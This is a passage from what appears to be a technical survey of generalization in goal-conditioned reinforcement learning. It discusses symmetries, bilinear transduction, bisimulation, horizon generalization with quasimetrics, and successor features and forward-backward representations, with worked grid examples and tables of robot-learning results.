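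Stacking also limits how far an agent can treat the blocks independently, because the lower blocks must be placed first. Akakzia and Sigaud's agents earned a reward for each correctly placed block, and often built the top of a stack first, then tried to lift it onto the base. The arm could lift two blocks together but not three, so the agents failed on stacks of four and five even when those stacks were in the training goals.

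Roles given by name cause a similar problem in teams. *MAWAM* (2026) presents a model for robots that handle objects together and distinguishes two kinds of swap. The first reorders the robots along with their cameras, states, actions and roles, and the model is approximately equivariant to it. The second swaps only the roles, so each robot keeps its cameras and controls but has a different job. Equivariance to the first swap does not determine how the model should respond to the second.

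The usual solution is to include such attributes in each object's description. *Permutation-equivariant neural networks applied to dynamics prediction* (2016) gave each particle an extra label when the particles were not identical. Zhou and colleagues add a number that distinguishes cubes from switches. If the descriptions include everything that matters, reordering the rows is again an exact symmetry, because it changes only the order of the list.

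However, the symmetry then covers fewer new cases. Suppose block A is heavy and B and C are light. Each row now includes a mass, which moves with the block's start and target. Besides the trained assignment, joint reordering now covers only 1, 3, 2, in which B and C swap starts. If all three masses differ, it covers only the trained assignment. The network has to learn from data how mass affects a push, and a mass beyond those in training is itself an out-of-range input.

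Policies that identify objects by name can also fail when the objects are rearranged. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, to pick up a named object from among five. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during the test. Success fell from 44% with familiar pairings of object and region to 0% with new ones. The hand finished within 5 cm of the right object in every trial with familiar pairings. With new pairings it did so in 2% of trials, although it still grasped some object in 31%. The policy had apparently learned where each named object usually was.

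SmolVLA has no built-in permutation symmetry, but adding one would not have supplied the missing pairings of objects and positions. Reordering the list keeps a mug's name and appearance with its position, so it never puts the mug in a region where only the plate had been. Haramati and colleagues avoid this gap for colours by randomly assigning them to the cubes in every episode. The data then contain each colour in many positions, and the network can learn that colour only indicates which target belongs to which cube. Randomising masses would give similar variety, but the network would also have to learn a different push for each mass.

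## Learning how goals relate instead of assuming a symmetry

A designer who cannot name the symmetry of a task can instead train a network on comparisons between examples. For instance, two demonstrations of pushing a puck to different targets show how the movements change with the target. A network that learns this relation can apply it to a target outside the training range. The designer still has to assume that the relation is simple and that the training data contain changes of the right size.

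### Anchors and differences

Netanyahu and colleagues call their method bilinear transduction. They write a new input x as a training example x′, called the anchor, plus a difference Δ = x − x′. The prediction is

h(x) = f(Δ) · g(x′).

The networks f and g each return a list of p numbers, called a code. The dot is the inner product used in the contrastive critic described earlier. If the output is an action with several components, each component has its own pair of codes.

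In training, the program picks pairs of examples at random, treats one of each pair as the anchor, and adjusts f and g to predict the correct output for the other. At test time, it picks an anchor whose difference from the new input is close to a difference between two training examples. The anchor and the difference are then both similar to those used in training, and only their combination is new.

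Suppose the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, so the differences between them run from −1 to 1. The point 1.5 is outside the interval, but it equals 0.8 plus 0.7, and training includes a difference of 0.7, for example between 0.2 and 0.9. The point 2.5 is 1.5 away from even the nearest anchor, 1, and no difference in training is that large. The method can therefore handle inputs from −1 to 2, one width of the training interval on either side. Netanyahu and colleagues found the same limit when they moved test points progressively farther from the training data. Predictions stayed accurate for about one data width and then failed.

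### The low-rank condition

A familiar anchor and a familiar difference determine the answer only if the outputs also follow a simple pattern. This pattern is easiest to see in a table with a row for each difference and a column for each anchor.

| | Anchor 0.2 | Anchor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference 0.1 | h(0.3) = 10 | h(0.9) = 20 |
| Difference 0.7 | h(0.9) = 20 | h(1.5) = ? |

If each code is a single number, every entry is a row number times a column number. The top entry doubles from the first column to the second, so the bottom entry must double too, which gives h(1.5) = 40. That is correct for a quantity that doubles every 0.6 units. For a quantity that grows by 10 every 0.6 units, the correct answer is 30, and single-number codes cannot produce it. Two-number codes can, because x′ + Δ is the inner product of (x′, 1) and (1, Δ), but they need a larger table, with at least two rows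 and two columns of known entries.

The table's rank is the shortest code length that reproduces the whole table. The low-rank condition is met when codes of length p can reproduce the correct outputs for every anchor and difference the method will use. The coverage condition requires training data for three of the table's four blocks. In the example, these are small differences from low anchors, small differences from high anchors, and large differences from low anchors. The known outputs must also vary enough to determine every number in the codes.

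Under these conditions, Netanyahu and colleagues prove that the average squared error on new inputs is at most

training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴),

provided the training error is no more than σ²/4κ. Here κ is larger when the training data cover the three blocks thinly, M is a limit on the size of the correct outputs, and σ is small when the known block barely determines the codes. The multiplier is never below 65, so the theorem does not promise a small error for any particular network. It promises that the error outside the training range shrinks to zero as the training error does. It also applies to single predictions, whereas a policy makes one at every step, and its mistakes can lead to states that the conditions do not cover.

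The guarantee weakens towards the edge of the reachable range. To predict h(1.5) from anchor 0.8, the known block can include anchors from 0 to 0.3 and differences from 0 to 0.2. To predict h(1.9) from anchor 0.95, it can include only anchors and differences from 0 to 0.05. Most functions hardly vary over such a small block, so σ is close to zero and the bound becomes very large.

This may also explain why the method extrapolated periodic functions well but did much worse on a randomly chosen polynomial of degree 8, although the test points were less than one data width away. The low-rank condition alone does not explain the difference. The rank was fairly low for the polynomial too, since codes of nine numbers can reproduce any polynomial of that degree exactly. The training data may not have determined all nine numbers accurately enough.

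### A pattern that grows

Bilinear transduction can learn a shift symmetry from data, but it can also extrapolate some functions that have none. One of Netanyahu and colleagues' test functions repeats a pattern every three units and multiplies it by the number m of complete periods so far:

f(x) = m × pattern(r),

where r is the position within the current period.

The function is not invariant to a shift of three units, because the output changes. It is not equivariant either, because equivariance would require a single rule that turns the old output into the new one, and here the same output can lead to two different values. For example, an output of 2.4 might be 8 × 0.3 at one point and 12 × 0.2 at another. One period later, the outputs are 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 and 13 × 0.2 = 2.6.

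The relation between examples is still simple. Moving k periods from an anchor x′ adds k copies of the pattern's value there, so

f(x′ + 3k) = f(x′) + k × pattern(r′).

This is the inner product of (1, k) and (f(x′), pattern(r′)), so two-number codes are enough for shifts by whole periods. In the experiment, bilinear transduction extrapolated the function, but a predictor with built-in equivariance did not.

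### Reaching, pushing and grasping

To control a robot, the program chooses an anchor demonstration whose goal differs from the new goal by an amount similar to those seen in training. At each time step, it predicts the next action from the demonstrated state at that step and the difference between that state and the robot's current state.

Netanyahu and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. In two, an arm had to reach for a point or push an object to a target. In the third, an Adroit hand had to pick up a ball and move it to a target. The table gives the average final distance from the target in metres. The target coordinates left out of the table had the same range in training and testing.

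| Task | Training targets | Test targets | Plain network | Linear model | Bilinear transduction | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | x from 0 to 0.4 | x from −0.4 to 0 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Pushing | x from 0 to 0.3 | x from −0.3 to 0 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Adroit hand | x and y from 0 to 0.3 | x and y from −0.3 to 0 | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.147 | 0.035 |

Each test region extends exactly one data width beyond the training region, which is the farthest the coverage condition allows.

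A linear model did as well as bilinear transduction on reaching, where the right movement is roughly the target position minus the hand position. A linear model can represent that rule and extend it to any target. Pushing is harder because the gripper must first get behind the object, and the linear model missed by 26 cm, compared with 2 cm for bilinear transduction. The inner product was essential to this result, since an ordinary network given the same anchors and differences missed by 16 cm.

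The Adroit result is weaker. Bilinear transduction more than halved the plain network's error, but the ball still ended about 15 cm from the target on average. The advantage on Adroit also shrank when the researchers first passed every model's inputs through periodic functions. The errors were then 0.365 for bilinear transduction and 0.398 for the plain network, although bilinear transduction kept a large lead on pushing.

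The method can also extrapolate quantities other than positions, such as the masses discussed in the previous section. In one task, a robot used a slider to strike a ball so that it rolled to a fixed target. The policies were trained on masses from 60 to 130, in the simulator's units, and tested on masses from 5 to 15. The average error was 0.149 for bilinear transduction, 0.469 for a plain network and 0.105 for the expert.

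### Choosing what to compare

Comparing every example with every other can hide a simple relation. Netanyahu and colleagues trained networks to predict where to grasp bottles, mugs and teapots in new positions, orientations and sizes. The difference between a teapot and a bottle has little bearing on where to grasp them. Comparing all objects with each other gave an error of 0.068, while comparing only objects of the same kind gave 0.027. A version that learned from 600 labelled examples which pairs to compare had an error of 0.024.

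Jung and colleagues apply the same idea to the stages of a task, since a hand about to grasp a mug has little in common with one already carrying it. Their program finds demonstrated states at a similar stage, and a learned scorer gives higher scores to anchors from which the bilinear model predicts well on held-out data. At test time, the program first looks for demonstrations whose goals differ from the new goal by an amount similar to those seen in training. The policy also predicts a distribution over actions, whereas the original method predicts a single action, which can be a bad average of two good ones.

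They repeated the pushing and Adroit tests with the same target regions, and added an equivariant policy whose symmetry they tuned to each task. The table shows success rates on out-of-range goals when the object's starting position also varied, first with the simulator's exact state and then with camera images. The last column averages all seven of their simulated settings.

| Policy | Pushing | Adroit hand | Seven settings |
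|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49%, 34% | 24%, 17% | 43%, 30% |
| Equivariant | 100%, 59% | 85%, 26% | 78%, 42% |
| Bilinear transduction | 94%, 57% | 99%, 29% | 86%, 58% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 100%, 83% | 100%, 54% | 96%, 79% |

With exact states, the equivariant policy, which has the symmetry built in, solved the pushing task completely. It was less reliable on other tasks, and when the ball in the Adroit task always started in the same place, it succeeded in only 27% of trials, about the same as the plain policy. Every method did worse with camera images. Bilinear Flow Policy kept the largest share of its success on average, and its lead over the equivariant policy grew from 18 to 37 percentage points. Learning the relation therefore seems most useful when the designer cannot easily specify how a symmetry acts on the input.

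Learning from images also requires a sensible way to subtract them. Jung and colleagues subtract features from a vision network that other researchers trained on separate data. In one comparison, this gave 76% success on out-of-range goals, compared with 45% for one trained from scratch on the demonstrations. Learned anchor selection reached 81%, compared with 67% for anchors matched by time step and 66% for random ones.

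In the mug task from the opening section, Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded in 51% of trials with the plate outside the demonstrated area, compared with 45% for the original method and 18% for the plain policy. Failures became more common as the plate was placed farther from the demonstrated area. In a second task, the robot had to insert a pipette into a test tube in a rack. The demonstrations used 10 of the rack's 32 holes, and success rates on the other 22 were 50%, 34% and 18% for the three methods in the same order. The original method often froze because it matched demonstrations by time step. Once the robot fell behind the demonstration, the difference between them drifted outside the training range and the policy stopped making progress.

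### Learning which tasks are analogous

Bilinear transduction needs coordinates in which differences are meaningful. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tries to learn such coordinates by identifying state-goal pairs that pose the same problem. Its example is telling a robot to do to a radish what it has just done to a carrot.

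Bisimulation is an older way of merging equivalent states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Goal-conditioned bisimulation applies this test to state-goal pairs. It is stricter than Ravindran and Barto's homomorphisms, which can relabel actions. If actions are compass directions, a state with its goal to the east is not bisimilar to one with its goal to the north.

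Exact matches are rare in continuous worlds, so Hansen-Estruch and colleagues use a distance between pairs. It compares the rewards that the policy earns from each pair now, then adds a discounted comparison of the pairs it reaches next. An encoder φ(s, g) learns codes whose distances match this measure. A second encoder, ψ, gives each single state a code, with the requirement that

ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g).

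This is a learned counterpart of the goal's position minus the agent's. To do an analogous task in a new scene, the program adds φ from the example to ψ of the current state. The sum is a code for the goal, so no one has to supply a picture of it.

The researchers prove that, for a given policy, the values of two pairs differ by no more than the distance between them. A policy that does well on one pair must therefore do about as well on any pair close to it. But the proof applies to the true distance, and the encoder's estimate of that distance may be wrong for a pair outside the training range.

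They tested the method on a simulated arm that opens and closes drawers and presses a button. The drawers varied in position, orientation and colour, and the irrelevant objects nearby also varied. When the goal came only as an example from a different scene, the policy succeeded in 40% of trials, against 28% for the best alternative. With ordinary goal images, it led on the drawer task (53% against 48%) but trailed a standard image encoder on the task with a button (44% against 52%). The test scenes were new but came from the same distribution as the training scenes, so the results do not measure transfer outside the training range.

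The reward-based distance depends on how many steps a task takes, a weakness that Hansen-Estruch and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the only reward comes on reaching the goal, a good policy earns the same sequence of rewards for any two goals ten steps away. Taken literally, the definition makes the distance between those two tasks zero, even if one goal lies east and the other north. The learned codes evidently retain more than the number of steps, since the nearest matches in φ usually had the robot in a similar position relative to the object.

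*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) compares actions instead of rewards, so two eastward walks in different corridors can have matching codes, while eastward and northward walks have different ones. The method uses these codes to train skills with a directional reward like the one in the earlier section on rotation. Each skill receives only the features of the state that affect how the body moves, which should stop it from memorising the maze.

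They trained a simulated four-legged robot in one maze, then trained a second policy to choose among its fixed skills in mazes with other layouts. This policy succeeded in 84% of trials in the new mazes. With the representation from 2022, the success rate was 0% both there and on new tasks in the original maze, so the comparison doesn't show that transfer in particular failed. In a separate test without further training, a planner directed the skills using sample states from the new maze. Success ranged from 55% to 76% for the four-legged robot. For a simple moving point, it was only 34% to 53%, while some standard methods exceeded 90%.

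### Longer trips from shorter ones

A trip much longer than any in training has no close analogue under either distance, and bilinear transduction cannot reach far beyond its data. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach study a property that can extend trips without limit. A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w on the way there:

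π(s, g) = π(s, w).

A robot at the far end of a hall should take the same first step whether it is going to the door or to the garden beyond it. For this to hold, the door must lie on a shortest route to the garden, so that d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g). Here s is the robot's position, w is the waypoint (the door), g is the garden, and d(x, y) is the length of the shortest route from x to y.

Horizon generalization means that a policy that is optimal on all short trips is optimal on all trips. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the policy is optimal. Suppose a policy acts optimally whenever the goal is less than 10 metres away. A goal 18 metres away has a waypoint at 9 metres, for which the policy already chooses the right step. Planning invariance means the policy chooses the same step for the goal as for the waypoint. The policy is therefore optimal for all goals less than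 20 metres away, and the same argument extends this to 40 metres, 80 metres and so on.

Planning invariance is not a group symmetry, because replacing a goal with a waypoint cannot be undone. Every goal beyond the door shares the door as a waypoint, so you cannot tell from the door which goal the robot had. The replacement also raises the optimal value, because the waypoint is nearer than the goal, whereas a symmetry of a group-invariant task leaves the optimal value the same.

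To obtain the property, Myers and colleagues use a quasimetric, a distance that may differ between the outward and return journeys but never exceeds the cost of going by way of a third point:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

A policy that always takes the action that leaves the smallest distance to the goal can provably be planning-invariant. Some network architectures satisfy the triangle inequality whatever their weights.

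The proof requires the policy to have mastered short trips everywhere, including around the distant goal. It covers new pairings of states the agent has already encountered, so it does not help with a plate in an untrained part of the table. A symmetry could supply the missing short trips. On the open plane, for example, a shift-equivariant policy that was also planning-invariant could complete the three-unit trip that shifts alone did not cover. Myers and colleagues leave open this use of symmetry to reach unseen states.

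In practice, errors accumulate with distance. The researchers measure this with η, the fraction of the success rate that remains when the distance to the goal doubles. If η is 0.8, three doublings leave about half the original success rate. On a simple navigation task, a contrastive method with a quasimetric network had an η of about 0.8, while similar methods that used ordinary straight-line distance between codes had about 0.5. Across the trained methods, those with higher η also gained less from a separate planner, as the theory predicts. A random policy gained nothing from a planner because it ignores the goal. It still reached few distant goals, because it had not mastered the short trips.

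Myers and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods kept part of their success, but none generalized perfectly, and both the training method and the network's design mattered. The researchers repeated the short-range training in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, and compared success at distances up to 50 metres. The quasimetric network again kept more of its success than a standard contrastive one.

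The triangle inequality can also make a network's estimates worse if the learned distances are wrong. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that one recent quasimetric method improves generalization to longer trips but can be sensitive to errors in the assumed structure. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) points out that a quasimetric links the distances of different trips without specifying which paths are blocked. If the network underestimates the distance between two points on opposite sides of a wall, the inequality spreads that error to every trip that appears shorter through the wall.

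## Successor features and changes in what is rewarded

A goal can be a set of preferences instead of a place. An animal values water more than food when it is thirsty and food more than water when it is hungry, although the landscape and the way it moves stay the same. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* to introduce a method for tasks that have the same dynamics but different rewards. The agent learns what each of its policies leads to, and later works out how much that is worth under new preferences.

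### Separating outcomes from preferences

The method describes each step by a short list of features, φ(s, a, s′). For example, one feature might be 1 when the agent picks up item A and 0 otherwise, and another might do the same for item B. A list of weights, w, assigns a worth to each feature, and the reward is the inner product

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

With w = (1, 0), item A is worth 1 and item B nothing. With w = (1, −1), picking up B costs 1.

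The value of a fixed policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. If φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the features of the next three steps, then

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …].

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w.

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent expects to accumulate if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. They do not depend on the reward weights w. If ψ = (0.9, 1), the policy is worth 0.9 under the weights (1, 0), 1.9 under (1, 1) and −0.1 under (1, −1). An agent can learn ψ with ordinary value-learning methods by treating each feature as the reward. If it doesn't know the new weights, it can estimate them by fitting a linear model to the rewards it receives.

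The equation is exact for every w, however far w is from the training weights. If the features predict each reward only to within δ, the value is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the method to rewards that the features cannot reproduce exactly.

But the equation gives the value of an old policy, and new weights may call for a different one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* made this caveat early on: the 2016 paper points out that successor features need adapting when the policy changes. The optimal value is the largest value that any policy achieves,

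Q\*(s, a) = max ψ(s, a) · w,

where the maximum runs over all policies. Each policy's value is linear in w, but the maximum is not.

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an agent that can either wait, for a reward of 0, or leave, for a reward of w. The optimal value is w when w is positive and 0 when it is negative. A straight line through the correct values at w = 1 and w = 2 would predict −1 at w = −1 instead of 0.

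### Generalized policy improvement

Suppose the agent has stored the successor features of several policies, ψ₁ to ψₙ. Given new weights, it can evaluate every action under every stored policy and take the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w.

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. The agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it can use different policies in different parts of the environment. The researchers prove that, from every state, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the predicted values.

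A further theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one. If stored policy j is optimal for the weights wⱼ, the loss under new weights w is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × minⱼ |w − wⱼ| + ε).

Here φmax is the largest norm of the feature vector, and the minimum is the distance from w to the nearest weights used in training. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has solved.

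The guarantee is weak in practice because the first factor is large. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 20, so if φmax is 1 and the predictions are perfect, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires trained weights within 0.005 of the new ones. With two features, covering every weight vector of length 1 this closely would take more than 600 stored policies. The actual loss can be much smaller than the guaranteed limit.

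### Which changes of weights are symmetries

Multiplying w by a positive number c multiplies the value of every policy by c, so the ranking of the policies and the best policy stay the same. These multiplications form a group because dividing by c undoes them, and the orbit of w is the ray from the origin through w.

Barreto and colleagues give the example of an agent that produces and sells goods whose prices vary. If every price and cost doubles, the best production plan stays the same. If only one price doubles, the best plan may change, and the symmetry can't be used to find the new one. Multiplying w by −1 reverses the ranking of policies, so the best policy becomes the worst, and the agent had no reason to learn the new best one.

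The error bound does not account for this symmetry. If the trained weights are (1, 0) and the new ones are (5, 0), the distance is 4 and the bound allows a loss of 80, although the stored policy is still optimal. A policy that is optimal for wⱼ is also optimal for every positive multiple of wⱼ, so we can tighten the bound by measuring the distance from w to the nearest ray from the origin through a trained weight vector. In this example, that distance is zero.

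### A detour around item B

A grid of six cells shows what policy improvement can do when the weights change direction.

| Start | B | A |
|---|---|---|
| C | D | E |

The agent moves north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Entering A ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. In training the weights were (1, 0), so the agent learned to go east twice, passing through B. The new weights are (1, −1).

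A policy needs an action for every cell, including those off its usual route. An east-first policy goes east along the bottom row to E and then north, while a north-first policy leaves the bottom row immediately and then goes east. Both take a shortest route to A from every cell, so both are optimal for the trained weights. The table gives their successor features for A and B, followed by the value under the new weights.

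| Cell and move | East-first policy stored | North-first policy stored |
|---|---|---|
| Start, east | (0.9, 1) → −0.1 | (0.9, 1) → −0.1 |
| Start, south | (0.729, 0) → 0.729 | (0.729, 0.81) → −0.081 |
| C, north | (0.81, 0.9) → −0.09 | (0.81, 0.9) → −0.09 |
| C, east | (0.81, 0) → 0.81 | (0.81, 0.9) → −0.09 |
| C, south (into the wall) | (0.729, 0) → 0.729 | (0.729, 0.81) → −0.081 |

With the east-first policy stored, the agent goes south from Start because 0.729 is greater than −0.1. From C it goes east. In D, going east is worth 0.9 and going north through B is worth −0.1, so it continues to E and then enters A. This is the best route under the new weights, and the agent finds it without further training.

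With the north-first policy stored, the agent also goes south from Start, but only because delaying the trip through B discounts its penalty. In C it pushes against the wall for the same reason, and it stays there forever. Its total reward is 0, which is better than the stored policy's −0.1, as the theorem guarantees, but well below 0.729.

The difference arises because the agent predicts the outcome of each new move as if it would follow the old policy afterward. To take the detour from C, the agent must depart from the north-first policy in C and again in D. If it learned the successor features of its improved policy, including what happens in D, it would find the detour in a second round of improvement. The bound allows a loss of 20 in both cases, because the distance between (1, 0) and (1, −1) is 1.

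### One feature for each cell

Successor features can also represent goals that are places. The simplest choice is one feature per cell, which is 1 when the agent enters or stays in that cell. This is close to Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which Barreto and colleagues generalized. To set a goal, the designer gives its cell a weight of 1 and every other cell 0. The value of an action is then the expected discounted number of visits to the goal.

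For example, an agent in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 8 can move left, move right or stay. It has trained with starts and goals in cells 0 to 5, and each stored policy walks to its goal and stays there. No stored policy goes to cell 8, so if that is the new goal, the predicted value is zero for every action in cells 0 to 6, and the agent has no reason to prefer right to left. From cell 7, moving right enters the goal directly, so that action has a positive value.

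The weights for any two different goals are √2 apart, whether the goals are neighbours or at opposite ends of the corridor, so the weights contain no information about which cells are close together. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of about 28, but even an agent that stays in the goal forever earns only 10.

Other features can provide a direction. Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance from the agent's position x to the goal g. Then

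−(x − g)² = −x² + 2gx − g²,

which is linear in the features (x², x, 1), with weights (−1, 2g, −g²). Every goal now has a list of weights, including goals outside the training range, and the value of each stored policy remains exact. For an agent in cell 5 with its goal in cell 8, staying is worth −90 and stepping right −85. It steps right, does so again in cells 6 and 7, and stops at the goal.

This success depends partly on the wall. If the corridor continues past cell 8, the same agent settles in cell 10. It evaluates each move as if it will then return to cell 5 and stay there, and being farther to the right delays that return. Policy improvement still finds a much better policy than any stored one, but it doesn't reliably find the right one.

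Barreto and colleagues tested distance features on a simulated two-joint arm. The agent trained on four of 12 target positions, and each of the 12 had a feature equal to minus the arm's distance from it. As the agent learned each training task, its performance also improved on the eight test targets, although it had no policies trained for them. But the test targets' features were part of training from the beginning, so the agent had learned how close each policy brought the arm to every test target, whereas a target outside the original 12 would have had no feature.

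### One network for many policies

Storing a separate set of successor features for each policy becomes impractical when there are many policies. Borsa and colleagues instead train one network to output universal successor features, ψ(s, a, z), where z is the list of weights for which the policy is meant to be optimal. Like universal value functions, these take the task as an input. The value of the policy for z under the weights w is ψ(s, a, z) · w.

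Giving the two lists of weights different roles helps in training. Because a recorded step includes its features, a program can calculate the reward the step would have earned under any z. The network can then learn a policy for z from data the agent collected while pursuing something else, much as hindsight relabelling reuses an episode for another goal.

For new weights w, the designer chooses which policies to compare. Setting z = w makes the distance in the error bound zero, but the network may be inaccurate at w if it has had little training nearby. Using only the trained weights makes the predictions more reliable, but the policies may not suit the new task. Borsa and colleagues' version of the bound includes both the distance between z and w and the network's approximation error.

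Their example of a traveller shows why the choice matters. The traveller can go directly to the best café or the best restaurant, or accept a small penalty to look for a place with both good coffee and good food. Training uses the weights (1, 0), for coffee alone, and (0, 1), for food alone. A traveller who wants both equally, with weights of about (0.71, 0.71), gets a reward of 0.71 from the café. Looking around leads to a place with a reward of 1, which the 0.07 penalty reduces to 0.93.

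Policy improvement over the two stored policies never has the traveller look around. It predicts that the traveller would incur the penalty for looking and then go to the café or restaurant anyway, for a total of 0.64. The same limitation trapped the agent in cell C. Universal successor features came close to optimal because the researchers also trained the network on random mixtures of the two preferences.

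Borsa and colleagues' main experiment, from 2018, used a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent saw the room through a camera and collected data under four sets of weights, each rewarding one type of object. The researchers then froze the network and tested it on other weights, including negative ones that required the agent to avoid certain objects.

All the agents performed fairly well, and those with universal successor features did considerably better than those with standard universal value functions. Comparing the policies for the four trained weights usually worked better than relying on the policy for the new weights. Adding the new policy to the comparison sometimes reduced performance, especially when some weights were negative. The researchers think errors in the new policy's predicted successor features probably caused this.

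The network had trained on negative weights, even though the agents had never received a negative reward. The program drew z at random around each trained list, so a weight centred on zero came out negative about half the time. When the researchers drew z from a wider range, the policy for the new weights improved until it almost matched the comparison of trained policies. Much of the transfer therefore seems to depend on which weights the network has trained on, even if the agent never collected data under them.

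### Forward-backward representations

A continuous world has infinitely many places, so an agent cannot have a separate feature for each one. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, instead learn a limited number of features from the agent's movements.

As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains, the method trains two networks, F and B, so that

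F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ M(s, a, s′) / ρ(s′).

Here M is the discounted frequency with which the agent visits s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy z, and ρ is how often s′ occurs in the reference data. F therefore describes which states a policy leads to, and B encodes each state that can be reached.

To set a task, the program averages r(s)B(s) over the reference data, which gives a list z. Multiplying F by this z gives

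F(s, a, z) · z = Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′),

where the sums run over the possible destinations s′. The last sum is the policy's value, so the agent takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z. If only one state g earns a reward, the sum that defines z has a single term, a positive multiple of B(g). Rescaling does not change the best policy, so the program can use B(g) itself.

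In forward-backward representations, F is the counterpart of universal successor features, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses identical networks for both. The two methods differ in how they obtain the features. According to *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), universal successor features need one training objective for the features and another for their discounted totals, while forward-backward representations use a single objective.

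In the corridor, a forward-backward agent could learn to reach cell 8 even if nobody had ever set it as a goal, because training includes policies for many different z. But it needs data from cell 8. If the data contain no visits to that cell, ρ is zero there, the ratio on the right of the first equation is undefined, and training does not determine B(8). The method therefore extends the set of goals only to places in the data.

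The choice of data is important for forward-backward representations. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they did better than successor features across a wider range of settings, but that the performance of earlier versions dropped on small datasets with little variety. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) trains several copies of the forward representation, F, and uses their disagreement to decide which data to collect next.

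*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that there is no reason to expect forward-backward features, which are learned for all tasks, to be the best ones when the designer knows the distribution of tasks. It also notes that the approach assumes the agent knows the reward fully at test time.

### Recent tests on unseen rewards and distant goals

In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) tested universal successor features on a three-by-four grid with one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. Each step had a penalty, and the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Training used four versions of the task, combining step penalties of 0.02 and 0.2 with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 that the agent moved as intended. The test covered 620 combinations, nearly all between the trained values.

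The universal successor features chose the best action in 86.7% of states on average. At every step cost, their predicted values were most accurate when the probability of moving as intended was slightly below 0.8, close to the average in training. The features could adjust to a new reward but could not represent new dynamics. Nikulski and colleagues' method, which adds a second list of weights to describe the dynamics, chose the best action in 93.6% of states.

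They also extended Barreto and colleagues' error bound to tasks with different dynamics. The new bound is small only if every stored policy was learned under dynamics close to those of the new task, because any stored policy might supply the action with the highest predicted value.

One version of their method, trained at a single step cost, had the largest errors in its predicted values but still chose the best action in 91.3% of states. This is possible because the choice depends only on which action has the highest predicted value.

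Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, tested policies in simulated mazes. The recorded trajectories crossed at most four maze cells, while the test goals required longer trips. The policies were trained to copy the recorded actions, with an additional objective that shaped the codes for states and goals. One such objective resembled the forward-backward loss. Another, the paper's own BYOL-γ, was to predict the code of a state some random time in the future. The table shows success rates.

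| Robot and maze | Copying alone | With forward-backward-style loss | With BYOL-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 45% | 64% | 58% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 3% | 23% | 19% |
| Humanoid, medium | 29% | 42% | 51% |
| Humanoid, large | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| Four-legged robot, medium, camera images | 67% | 49% | 68% |

Learning where states lead helped in every maze when the policy received exact states, but with camera images, the forward-backward-style loss reduced success in the medium maze. The researchers chose the best strength of the additional objective separately for each method and environment, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

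Every method succeeded less often as goals moved beyond the length of the recorded trajectories. In an even larger maze, no method reached the most distant goals. The goals were new combinations of familiar states, so even the successes do not show that the methods can reach places missing from the data.

### Adding spatial symmetry

A designer can combine successor features, which handle changes in reward weights, with spatial symmetries, which handle changes in location. The number of items an agent picks up stays the same when the whole scene is shifted. If the policy also uses relative positions and the dynamics are symmetric, its successor features ψ are the same in every shifted copy of the scene. The agent can then apply new weights in a new place without relearning ψ or the policy.

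Features can also change with the scene, as long as they change predictably. Suppose that transforming a step by T rotates or reorders its features, which we can write as multiplication by a matrix K:

φ(Ts, Ta, Ts′) = K φ(s, a, s′).

As in the contrastive critic, changing both lists together preserves their inner product, so the transformed step earns the same reward under the weights Kw as the original step earned under w. If the dynamics are symmetric too, this is a group-invariant task in which w takes the place of the goal, and the coverage rule applies. Universal successor features can have this symmetry built in by requiring

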